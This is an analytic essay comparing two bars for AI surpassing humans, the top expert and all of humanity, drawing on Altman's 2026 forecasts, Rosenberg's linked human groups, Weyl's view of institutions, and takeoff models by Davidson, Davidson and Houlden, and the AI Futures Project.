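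AI cannot overtake humanity before it overtakes the top expert if overtaking humanity means beating everyone's pooled effort on each task, and both comparisons use the same tasks, people and tools. Humanity includes the top expert and can give that person the job, so an AI that beats humanity at a task also beats the expert. Anyone who expects AI to overtake humanity first must therefore be comparing totals instead of performance on each task, or using different people, tasks or tools for the two comparisons.

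### Altman's forecast for the end of 2028

In a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a forecast about total intellectual capacity. He said that by the end of 2028, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside of ..." (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). The forecast depends on OpenAI being right that early versions of "true superintelligence" may be only a couple of years away. Altman called the statement extraordinary and said that OpenAI could be wrong.

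Altman's forecast uses a loose version of the humanity bar. It pools the AI in all data centers, whoever owns it, and compares its total intellectual capacity, not its ability to solve the hardest problem, with that of the people of 2028 without data center AI. Altman did not say how he measures intellectual capacity or how he would divide a lawyer working with a chatbot between "inside" and "outside" data centers. Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* paraphrased the capacity outside data centers as capacity in human minds, which is narrower than what he said, since laptops and phones are also outside data centers.

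Altman said next in the speech that superintelligence would, at some point in its development, run a major company better than any executive or do better research than the best scientists, which is close to the expert bar. He gave no date for that. So AI could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity in 2028, as he uses the phrase, and still not outperform the best executives or scientists.

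By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's chips could supply about 7 million digital workers in 2025. If that number grew tenfold a year, it would reach 7 billion in three years, close to the number of people alive. If it grew threefold a year, it would reach only about 190 million. This rough check makes Altman's date plausible on the faster trend, even before counting other companies' chips. But those workers can do only what GPT-5 could do, so the calculation estimates how many there could be and doesn't show when AI will pass the expert bar.

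Altman repeated the forecast on 11 March 2026 at an infrastructure conference in Washington (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He also described a second threshold, when a chief executive, a president or a Nobel-winning scientist can no longer do the job without heavy use of AI. He expects this to take a little longer, "but probably not a lot longer" (Rev transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). His reason is that no human executive can talk to every employee and customer or be an expert in every field. He still expects companies to need a person who exercises judgment and stands behind decisions. Someone who can't work without AI may still contribute something that AI can't, so this threshold is not the expert bar either.

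AI systems could also have more total capacity than humanity without outperforming humanity working together. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined MoltBook, a large online society of autonomous AI agents, and found that it did no better than individual leading models on complex reasoning tasks. The agents rarely combined information that was spread among them, often failed at trivial coordination, and left most posts without a reply. A better-organized group might do much better.

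### A baseline that rises with AI

Bostrom's chart shows the abilities of an individual human and of civilization as flat lines. One participant in the online reading group objected that the lines should slope upwards, because the tools and information available to people keep improving. In a slow takeoff, people would work with tools that contain more and more AI. A team with such tools might eventually reach what people in 2014 would have called strong superintelligence.

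Another comment in the discussion was about the crossover, the point after which AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work. If people become more capable, they also contribute more to improving AI, so AI must reach a higher level before its own contribution exceeds theirs. Bostrom's threshold for strong superintelligence doesn't change, so AI could reach it while people were still doing most of the work of improving AI.

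The gap can be much longer if humanity's output also grows. In the earlier illustrative case, the AI workforce starts at 10 million and has to match 1 billion human experts. If the AI workforce grew tenfold a year while AI tools doubled humanity's output every year, AI would gain on humanity only fivefold a year, and the gap would grow from 2 years to 2.9. If the AI workforce only tripled each year, the same doubling of human output would lengthen the gap from 4.2 years to 11.4. AI would never catch up if human output grew as fast as the AI workforce.

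AI also could never get ahead of humanity if people could use every AI tool, like the grandmasters who have the chess program. A forecaster has to rule this out, and there are three main ways to do it.

**Comparing AI with the humans of a past year** is the simplest solution, and the forecasting site Metaculus does this with the humans of 2021. The bar never moves, so forecasts made years apart refer to the same thing. This method usually gives the earliest date and the shortest gap. But if the reference year is old, AI could pass the humanity bar before the expert bar, even when the test is the hardest problem. An AI that has read about CRISPR gene editing has an advantage over all of humanity in 2010, even if it knows no more than a biology student does today. The comparison is fair only if the expert bar uses the same year.

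If the baseline is **today's humans without AI**, it should rise slowly, because people keep what they have learned since 2010 or 2021, including what they learned from AI. The gap should therefore be a little longer than with humans of a past year. The baseline could also fall if people lose skills that they hand over to AI. In the Cheeky Pint interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman recalled an outage of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When the interviewer suggested that everyone at the company had forgotten how to code, Altman replied "not all the way". This joking exchange is weak evidence, but if the loss became widespread, AI could surpass humanity as a whole partly because unaided people had become less capable. The forecaster must also decide whether search engines and chess programs count as AI.

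Genewein and colleagues considered a test that is met when people add nothing to AI, but did not adopt it. This test will usually give the latest date, because a person who catches one mistake in a thousand pages still adds something. By then, AI may have outperformed all unaided humans for years. If the tasks include taking responsibility for a decision, the date may never come. For tasks with very short deadlines it could come early, since someone who needs a minute to read the question can't help an AI that has to answer within a second.

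*Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI's greatest potential lies in helping people reason together, and that people and AI together could solve complex problems that neither can solve alone. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not prove that such problems will persist. As long as they do, AI has not passed this last version of the bar.

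### Rosenberg's linked groups

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, thinks people can keep their combined ability ahead of AI for a while by using AI to connect with one another. In a 2024 VentureBeat article, he predicted that AI would soon outthink every individual, and he called the most that people can achieve together "peak humanity". In his systems, AI agents take part in real-time discussions so that groups too large for an ordinary conversation can still reach a joint answer.

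The article reports two experiments in which groups took IQ tests. In 2019, groups of 6 to 10 people with an average IQ of 100 scored 114 together. In a 2024 study with Carnegie Mellon University, groups of 35 randomly chosen people averaged 128, which is better than about 97% of individuals. OpenAI's o1 model had just scored 95 on an IQ test that was not available online, well below the groups' scores.

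However, the group's score of 128 is about what its most gifted member probably would have scored alone. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the best of 35 randomly chosen people would typically score about 130. Matching the best member is still useful, because groups often fail to notice who that is. But the result is not evidence that linked groups can beat top experts, let alone that billions of linked people could stay ahead of AI.

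*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting instead. Groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans discussed each of 50 NBA games for five minutes and predicted the winner after applying the bookmakers' handicap, which is meant to make each game an even bet. They were right in 31 games (62%). Guessing would do that well about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Accuracy rose to 68% after the researchers left out the 12 games with the least lively discussion. Taken alone, that figure is significant, but it is weaker evidence than a significant result for all 50 games would be.

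Rosenberg also has a commercial interest in the idea, as chief scientist of Unanimous AI, which sells the technology. *Hyperchat AI*, on the company's website, describes its goal of "collective superintelligence" as solutions that no individual could reach alone. Because this compares the group only with individuals, a group could achieve it and still be far below the humanity bar.

If he is right, the humanity bar depends on how well people are connected as well as on how many there are. In the earlier formula, better connections would raise humanity's k, because people would lose less effort to duplication and waiting. Suppose humanity's k rose from 0.5 to 0.55 while the AI workforce's stayed at 0.5. To match a billion experts, AI would then need about 8 billion workers of equal quality instead of 1 billion, which adds 0.9 years to the gap at tenfold annual growth and 1.9 years at threefold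 growth. AI copies could use similar methods to work together, which would cancel some or all of humanity's advantage.

Rosenberg wrote that whether the lead lasts depends on whether AI keeps accelerating or reaches a plateau. He hoped that linked groups would give people enough time to work out how to protect themselves. AI has kept improving since then. Altman said in Washington that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between o1 and GPT-5.4, in roughly 16 months.

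### Weyl's case that superintelligence already exists

Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He gave corporations, democracies and religions as examples, because they can do things that people can't do on their own. He also cited Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers selected information about the whole production process, so the workers could improve their own steps without anyone having to understand everything about making a car.

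Corporations outperformed the best individual at some tasks long before computers existed, but they don't do so at every task. A corporation will probably find no better chess move than its best player would. It is also made of people, so it can't count as an AI that surpasses either the top expert or all of humanity.

Weyl's argument matters more for what counts as humanity. Adding up the abilities of 8 billion people leaves out what their institutions contribute. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes Friedrich Hayek's explanation of what markets contribute. A price summarizes a vast number of economic relationships, so a buyer can respond to a copper shortage without knowing its cause. An AI that outproduced every worker might still allocate goods worse than markets do. A forecaster who includes institutions should therefore expect a higher bar for surpassing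 humanity, and a longer gap after AI surpasses the top expert, than a count of workers implies.

Institutions can also get worse. Weyl thinks they depend on common knowledge, which is what people know, know that others know, and know that others know they know. *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here* (Columbia Data Science Institute, 2025) reports his argument that online propaganda and polarization erode this knowledge, which can leave a society less able to act together even when its members are well informed. He points to Taiwanese software that groups users by viewpoint and highlights posts that people on different sides agree with. Humanity would become harder for AI to surpass if such tools spread, but if common knowledge kept eroding, AI could surpass humanity sooner without improving.

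In the abstract of his talk *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), Weyl wants people, their environment and machines to become a single global superintelligence, rather than have AI and humanity compete. He regards AI as another way to map and extend human relationships, and thinks that systems cut off from people are dangerous and less useful because they lack feedback. If he is right about usefulness, an AI working alone could take much longer to outperform humanity as a whole than one embedded in companies and markets. But an embedded AI uses market prices, scientific journals and the judgment of the people who work with it, so some of its performance is due to humanity. The usual definitions of superintelligence limit the tools that people may use, and they would also have to specify which human institutions the AI may use.

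## Takeoff models that count AI workers

The examples so far have used a constant growth rate for the AI workforce, but AI that does research could raise that rate. Some takeoff models calculate this feedback.

Tom Davidson built a detailed takeoff model in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He counted a task as automatable if companies would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year. The 20% starting point, which he admitted was fairly arbitrary, is far below the expert bar, so his takeoff lengths don't measure the gap between the expert and humanity bars. His end point, however, is close to a version of the humanity bar.

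### From a compute requirement to a takeoff

Davidson defined AGI as AI that can perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumed that enough computation could have trained it even with 2020 algorithms, and his median guess for the amount was 10^36 FLOP. This requirement is in effective compute, so better algorithms reduce the physical computation developers need.

In Davidson's model, AI masters the easier tasks first. In his central scenario, a training run worth 10^32 FLOP produces AI that can do 20% of tasks, and one worth 10^36 produces AGI. The evidence for this ten-thousandfold gap was weak. People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, and extending the pattern suggests a gap of about a hundredfold. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed the gap might be two jumps of that size, or about a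 hundred thousandfold. He thought anything from tenfold to a hundred millionfold was plausible.

If human investment alone raised the effective compute of the largest training run, that compute would grow about threefold a year, and takeoff would last about eight years.

AI that can do part of the research shortens this. If AI does half of all research tasks, researchers can spend all their time on the other half, so they get at least twice as much done. Output rises further if AI does its own half on a much larger scale, until the human half holds everything up. When AI does a share x of the tasks, the gain lies between

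1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

The exponent 3 reflects Davidson's best guess about how severe the human bottleneck is. The gain is between 2 and 8 times with half the tasks automated, and between 4 and 64 times with three quarters automated. Faster research improves software and chips, a richer economy spends more on training, and the next training run automates more tasks.

In Davidson's simulations, this feedback made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. A toy calculation in his notes gives the same number. Let x now be the share of tasks that people still do, which falls from 0.8 to 0 during takeoff. At a constant speed of 1, that takes 0.8 units of time. If the speed is instead 1/x, so it doubles whenever x halves, takeoff takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times less. The stretch from 80% to 100% automation then takes a sixteenth of the total, or about two months of a three-year takeoff.

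### Enough copies to replace everyone

In Davidson's model, AI can perform a task if a single copy could do it well enough. It can automate the task only if developers could also run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. His AGI milestone therefore requires one copy, while full automation requires enough copies to take over all human cognitive labour.

Davidson's full automation threshold is close to a bar that compares AI with humanity's total work. It counts all AI systems together, since many narrow AIs can share the work, and it uses the 2020 economy as the reference. It is stricter than a simple total because AI must be able to do every task, but it only requires AI to match human output, not to solve harder problems.

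AGI in Davidson's sense is also lower than the expert bar, because most professionals aren't the best in their field. The time from AGI to full automation is therefore the time it takes to run enough copies of a competent professional. His model tracks the computing power available for running AI, so it could produce this time, but his summary doesn't report it. The closest figure is in a note comparing how long AI takes to go from being able to perform 20% of tasks to being able to perform all of them with how long it takes to go from automating 20% to automating all. The two durations usually differ by less than a year, because developers rarely run short of computing power for running copies. This is only indirect evidence about the delay after AGI, because a similar delay between being able to perform 20% of tasks and automating them would cancel part of it in the comparison.

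Davidson's estimate of how many copies of an AGI could run at once suggests that the delay would be close to zero. He assumed that one AGI needs 10^16 FLOP per second to run. With that and some other assumptions, he calculated that by the time developers had trained the first AGI, they could run about 10 trillion of them, or more than a thousand for every person alive.

Full automation could even come before AGI. A model often gives better answers if it can think for longer, for example by generating many solutions and choosing the best. OpenAI found that choosing from 100 solutions improved a model's results on math problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson imagined a training run 100 times too small for AGI, with enough computing power to run 100 billion AGIs. If developers used that power for longer thinking, the weaker model might do as much work as a billion AGIs.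 He thought this could cut the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more, and it moved his best-guess dates about five years earlier. AI would then meet the humanity bar before it could match even a professional without the extra thinking time, and well before it matched the best experts.

### Davidson's takeoff probabilities

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. He ran them once with his median requirement for AGI, about 10^36 FLOP, and once with a median of about 10^31, because some researchers thought his was too high. The table shows the time from 20% to 100% automation in the simulations where full automation happens before 2100.

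| | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of takeoffs are shorter than | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Half are shorter than | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90% are shorter than | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |

A lower requirement for AGI shortens takeoff for two reasons. The distance from 20% to 100% can't be greater than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so it is shorter when AGI is easier to reach. The largest training runs would also still use a small fraction of the world's chips, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of them.

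Davidson's final estimates gave more weight than these results to a sudden jump in AI ability, and to delays the model leaves out, such as collecting training data and putting AI to work in research. With the higher requirement, his probabilities were about 25% for a takeoff of less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. With the lower one, they were about 40%, 70% and 90%. All these figures cover a period that starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, so on their own they are of little use for estimating the gap.

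### From AGI to superintelligence

The more relevant forecast is Davidson's guess that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to slow down. He defined superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at roughly 100% of cognitive tasks, which is close to a margin definition.

He argued that human researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. AGIs would multiply the research effort more than tenfold, even before counting their longer hours and possibly higher speed, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less. He expected a year to be enough even if software had become harder to improve by then, or if slow experiments and months-long training runs delayed progress. He put the chance of a temporary software intelligence explosion at about 65%.

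If he was right, the gap would be shorter than a year for a humanity bar that counts total work. AI would reach full automation at about the same time as AGI, or earlier, and would pass the expert bar before superintelligence, assuming that "very significantly" surpassing humans includes surpassing the best of them. It would probably pass the humanity bar first, since trillions of competent copies could replace all human thinking before any of them equalled the best expert. This reasoning doesn't extend to a humanity bar that requires solving the hardest problems.

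However, Davidson said he had mostly focused on the transition to AGI, and he didn't build his model to describe what happens after full automation. The model converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform, which can't exceed 100%. Beyond that point, the model can count copies and add up their output, but it can't measure how much better than a professional each copy has become. His estimate of less than a year is therefore a judgment about how fast software would improve, and the simulations don't test it against a defined level of superintelligence.

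### What newer inputs change

Davidson's dates are now mainly of historical interest, because effective compute has grown much faster than his model assumed. A LessWrong post, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, reran the model with newer inputs. The original interactive version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed about 12-fold growth. Changing only this growth rate moved the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

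The post also lowered the compute requirement. It estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and it kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Together, these estimates put the requirement for full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, one five-thousandth of Davidson's. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. The post's scenarios range from 2026, which now looks too early, to 2035, with an average of 2030. The 2.5% estimate is the weakest input, and the post acknowledges it is hard to ground in evidence.

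In the updated model, the effective compute of the largest training runs grows about ten billionfold in the two years around full automation. The post therefore predicts a fast transition from AGI to ASI. But part of that growth is a ten-thousandfold improvement in hardware efficiency, or about 13 doublings in two years, whereas earlier forecasts assumed one doubling every two and a half years. Most of the growth also comes after full automation, where the model is least reliable.

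A lower training requirement brings AGI forward but leaves developers with fewer copies of it. The table counts copies by Karnofsky's method, which divides the computation used for training by the computation needed to run one copy for a year. The gap formula then gives the time the workforce would take to reach an illustrative 1 billion. The table assumes that running one copy always takes 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms help training and running equally. The figures are calculated from the sources' inputs, and no source gives the durations.

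| Requirement for AGI | Copies for one year | Time to 1 billion at g = 10 | Time to 1 billion at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's median | 3 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP, updated estimate | 630 million | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 10^31 FLOP, Davidson's lower case | 32 million | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 32,000 | 4.5 years | 9.4 years |

Davidson warned that if training AGI took less than 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research significantly. So people who expect AGI soon because they think training it will take little compute should also expect a longer wait between its arrival and the point when AGIs outnumber humans, unless running it also takes little compute. Davidson's claim that compute for running AI is rarely a bottleneck depends on his high estimate of the training requirement.

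### A model that starts where Davidson's stopped

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate the period after AI takes over AI research. They start with AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. "Equally capable" means as good as the average researcher at the company, so the starting point is below the expert bar even in AI research, and it doesn't cover law or medicine.

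The model keeps the number of chips constant, so only software improves. Better software means more research labour, which produces still better software. The simulation's inputs are how much faster progress becomes at the start, whether it then speeds up or slows down, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

Running 30 times as many copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, speeds up progress by much less than 900 times, because researchers need chips for experiments and get in one another's way. In a simple version of the model, the extra copies speed up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8 times, and the faster thinking by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, which multiply to about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers and other methods gave estimates from 5 to 28 times for AI at about this level. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI may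 already have made the easiest improvements.

### The returns parameter r

Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the extra labour that better software provides outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and each doubling is quicker. In the model,

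next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how well research divides among parallel workers, and 0.3 is a typical value. At that value, if r = 2.5, each doubling takes about 12% less time than the last, and progress is twice as fast after five or six doublings. But if r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so progress slows and the explosion dies out.

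Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from Epoch AI's data on image-recognition software. They doubled it because better software also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for techniques that improve a model after its main training. They cut it to 3 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines on which to find easy gains. Finally, they lowered it to a median of 1.2 to account for improvements getting harder by about 2030. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Several of these adjustments are educated guesses, and changing any one of the larger ones could move the median across 1.

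The model also lowers r steadily as software improves, until r reaches zero at the limit of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden put that limit at 10^6 to 10^16 times the starting efficiency, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

### Results and what they mean for the workforce

In the simulations, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 40% chance that they happen within four months. The chance of more than ten years of progress within one year is about 20%, rising to 32% if AI speeds up research gradually before the starting point. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with both chips and software improving, so software alone has to improve twice as fast to match it. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models barely changes the results.

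Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many parallel AI workers the same chips can run. They convert any gain in speed or ability into the number of extra workers that would be equally useful. This is nearly a count of expert-equivalents, although it includes only what workers add to AI research. Software measured this way has recently doubled every three months. Three years of AI progress equal six years of software progress, which is 24 doublings, or about 17 million times as many workers.

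Most of that number is an estimate of how much smarter AI workers are worth. Davidson and Houlden give an example that uses a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which separates the number of workers from their quality. Six years of AI progress raise effective compute about a millionfold. Greenblatt guessed that this might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 copies at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million copies, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The new copies would be about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above the median expert.

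Leaving out the gain in quality, the company's workforce would grow 4,000-fold, from 900,000 to 3.6 billion expert-equivalents, which is more than the illustrative one billion for humanity. If the growth rate is constant over the six years, the workforce would multiply by about 63 in three years.

The table shows how long software improvements alone would take to bring a workforce up to 1 billion expert-equivalents if progress stayed at its initial speed, as it would with r = 1. The speed-ups are the bottom, middle and top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and the durations are calculated from their inputs and Greenblatt's guess.

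| AI workforce at the start | Years of recent AI progress needed | Time if software improves 2 times as fast | 8 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000, from Davidson and Houlden's example | 5.1 | 5.1 years | 15 months | 4 months |
| 10 million, illustrative | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 300 million, from Karnofsky | 0.9 | 10 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |

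With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the illustrative case took two years, and a median speed-up would cut that to ten months. This case needs 3.3 years of progress, which has a little less than a 60% chance of fitting into a single year in the simulations. That may not be the first year after the starting point, because progress can take time to accelerate. The smallest workforce needs about five years of progress, so its chance is between 20% and 60%. New chips, which the model leaves out, would shorten all of these times, as would any gain in quality. The model also assumes no pauses for safety checks or legal review, which would lengthen them.

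The comparison also assumes that AI beats the top expert in every field at the same time as it takes over AI research. If it took over research first, much of the explosion could be over before AI matched the best surgeon or judge, and once it did, the chips could immediately run billions of copies.

Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They estimate roughly a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project. The limit on software is especially uncertain. A reader commented on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the range for this limit was too narrow. One of its authors replied that the criticism was fair and that a wider range would put more probability on very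 dramatic explosions.

Davidson and Houlden cite more skeptical researchers, Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. By Greenblatt's conversion, a tenfold improvement would multiply the workforce by only about four, so 10 million expert-equivalents would become 40 million. If the workforce then grew only as fast as companies added chips, about 2.5-fold a year, it would take another three and a half years to reach a billion.

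## A takeoff model that measures distance above the best expert

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers, so their model never marks the point at which AI overtakes the best expert. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, does mark that point. It has another milestone at a fixed distance above the best expert, but none where AI overtakes all of humanity. The time between its top two milestones is therefore the wait for superintelligence defined as beating the best expert by a fixed margin. This equals the wait between overtaking the best expert and overtaking humanity only if AI happens to overtake humanity at that same distance, which depends on how many copies are running.

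### From automated coding to superintelligence

The model simulates how fast a leading AI company improves its software as AI takes over the research. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, it lets the company's stock of chips grow.

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Automate all AI research, choosing experiments as well as the company's best researcher |
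| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Lead the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Up to AC, the model relies on METR's time horizons, which measure the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess how long a horizon AC requires and extend the trend to that point. They adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI already gives researchers, and for the chance that horizons grow faster and faster. Between AC and SAR, AI writes all the code and gets better at picking experiments. After SAR, people no longer contribute to the research, and AI improves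 itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. SIAR, TED-AI and ASI belong to this last stage.

TED-AI is another name for the expert bar, although the test for it is looser than the headline definition. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US. This excludes in-person work, such as surgery, and the hardest 5% of remote jobs. The system must also be able to run enough copies to do any 10% of the jobs using half of the country's AI computing power.

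The test for ASI has the same 95% of jobs and three months but adds the margin. Its "median professional" is the hypothetical median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Otherwise, the requirement would depend on how large and selective each profession is. The test sets no condition on the number of copies.

### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to drive any very fast takeoff, because a shortage of chips for experiments soon limits the gains from faster coding. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times in the model. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so doubling taste has the same effect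 as doubling the number of experiments.

As in Davidson and Houlden's model, better software improves research, which in turn improves software. In this model, two numbers determine whether that loop speeds up or slows down.

- M measures how much better software improves taste. A tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research output by 10^M.
- β measures how hard improvements are to find. For a tenfold gain in efficiency, the company's accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 10^β.

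To double research output, efficiency has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/M), so accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/M). Each doubling of output therefore takes 2^(β/M) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the company now does research twice as fast. The ratio b between one doubling time and the previous one is

b = 2^(β/M) / 2 = 2^(β/M − 1)

If M is larger than β, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, even without new chips or better coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a taste-only singularity. In their median case, β/M is 0.315/0.248, or about 1.27, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. Doublings speed up in 38% of their simulations. In 17% of all simulations, they speed up at least as sharply as in the older AI 2027 model, where b was about 0.7.

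If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 30 months when b is 1.2 and 11 months when b is 0.7. With b at 0.7, any number of further doublings would fit into about two more months, until AI neared the limits of intelligence. Takeoff in the simulations is faster than b alone implies, because the company keeps adding chips and coding automation still helps a little. Even so, some simulated intelligence explosions fizzle out, and AI reaches ASI only after the company has acquired much more computing power.

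The median case is close to the dividing line. Raising M by about a quarter, from 0.248 to 0.315, would bring b down to 1. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate M from surveys of how much better a top researcher's choices are than a median researcher's, and from how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves, although it matters more than any other parameter for a fast takeoff.

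### The time from TED-AI to ASI

Lifland published probabilities for the whole period from AC to ASI, both directly from the model with his inputs and adjusted for what the model leaves out.

| AC to ASI takes less than | Lifland's model result | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to appear than those of better software, but they might matter within a year. He also thinks companies with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

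The period from AC to ASI starts well before AI reaches the expert bar, so it is longer than the time from TED-AI to ASI. Expert-level work in every field includes coding, so TED-AI can't come before AC. If ASI arrives within a year of AC, it must also arrive within a year of TED-AI. On Lifland's overall view, there is therefore at least a 30% chance that ASI follows TED-AI within a year, and at least a 60% chance that it follows within three years.

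In the AXRP interview, recorded early in 2026, Lifland gave medians of about 2 years from AC to ASI and about 1.25 years from AC to TED-AI. Subtracting gives nine months from TED-AI to ASI, but the difference between two medians isn't generally the median of the difference. For example, in three equally likely futures, AC to TED-AI could take 0.5, 1.25 and 4 years, and TED-AI to ASI could take 1.5, 0.25 and 3 years. The medians would match Lifland's, at 1.25 years to TED-AI and 2 years in total, but the median from TED-AI to ASI would be 1.5 years. The subtraction would be exact if the futures that reached TED-AI faster always went faster from there to ASI too. This is probably close to true, because the same inputs govern both periods in the model, so nine months is a reasonable rough guess.

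His median dates of 2032 for AC, 2035 for TED-AI and 2036 for ASI give a similar answer, with one year between the last two. Lifland warned against inferring durations from such dates. His medians for AC and TED-AI are three years apart, but he expects that step to take only 1.25 years. The medians are further apart because both the arrival date of AC and the length of the step have a long tail of late outcomes. He gave no direct figure for the time from TED-AI to ASI. His 80th percentile for AC to ASI was about ten years, so he thinks a slow takeoff is a real possibility.

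The model is also least reliable at this end of its range. Its main output is how well AI does AI research, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their milestones for general capabilities are "calculated very roughly". There is little evidence on how skill at AI research translates to skill at law, medicine or management. If AI mastered research well before other work, it might already have covered much of the margin in most fields by the time it reached TED-AI. Kokotajlo doesn't much trust the model's dates, and he trusts its takeoff speeds even less.

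### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The December 2025 model replaced a simpler forecast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that the company's computing power would then stay constant. A superhuman coder is a stricter milestone than AC, because the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has researchers, each 30 times as fast as its best coder.

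Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median date | Human-only years to the next milestone | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 times |
| SAR | July 2027 | 19 | 25 times |
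| SIAR | November 2027 | 95 | 250 times |
| ASI | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that, at the 2025 pace, it takes 10 years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher and 5 more to match its best one, so accumulated research has to grow by half. An AI whose lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median needs two more increases by half, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to 33.75, which is about 19 extra years. That work would take nine months with a 25-fold speed-up and one month with a 250-fold speed-up. The speed-up rises along the way, and the simulated median is just under four months.

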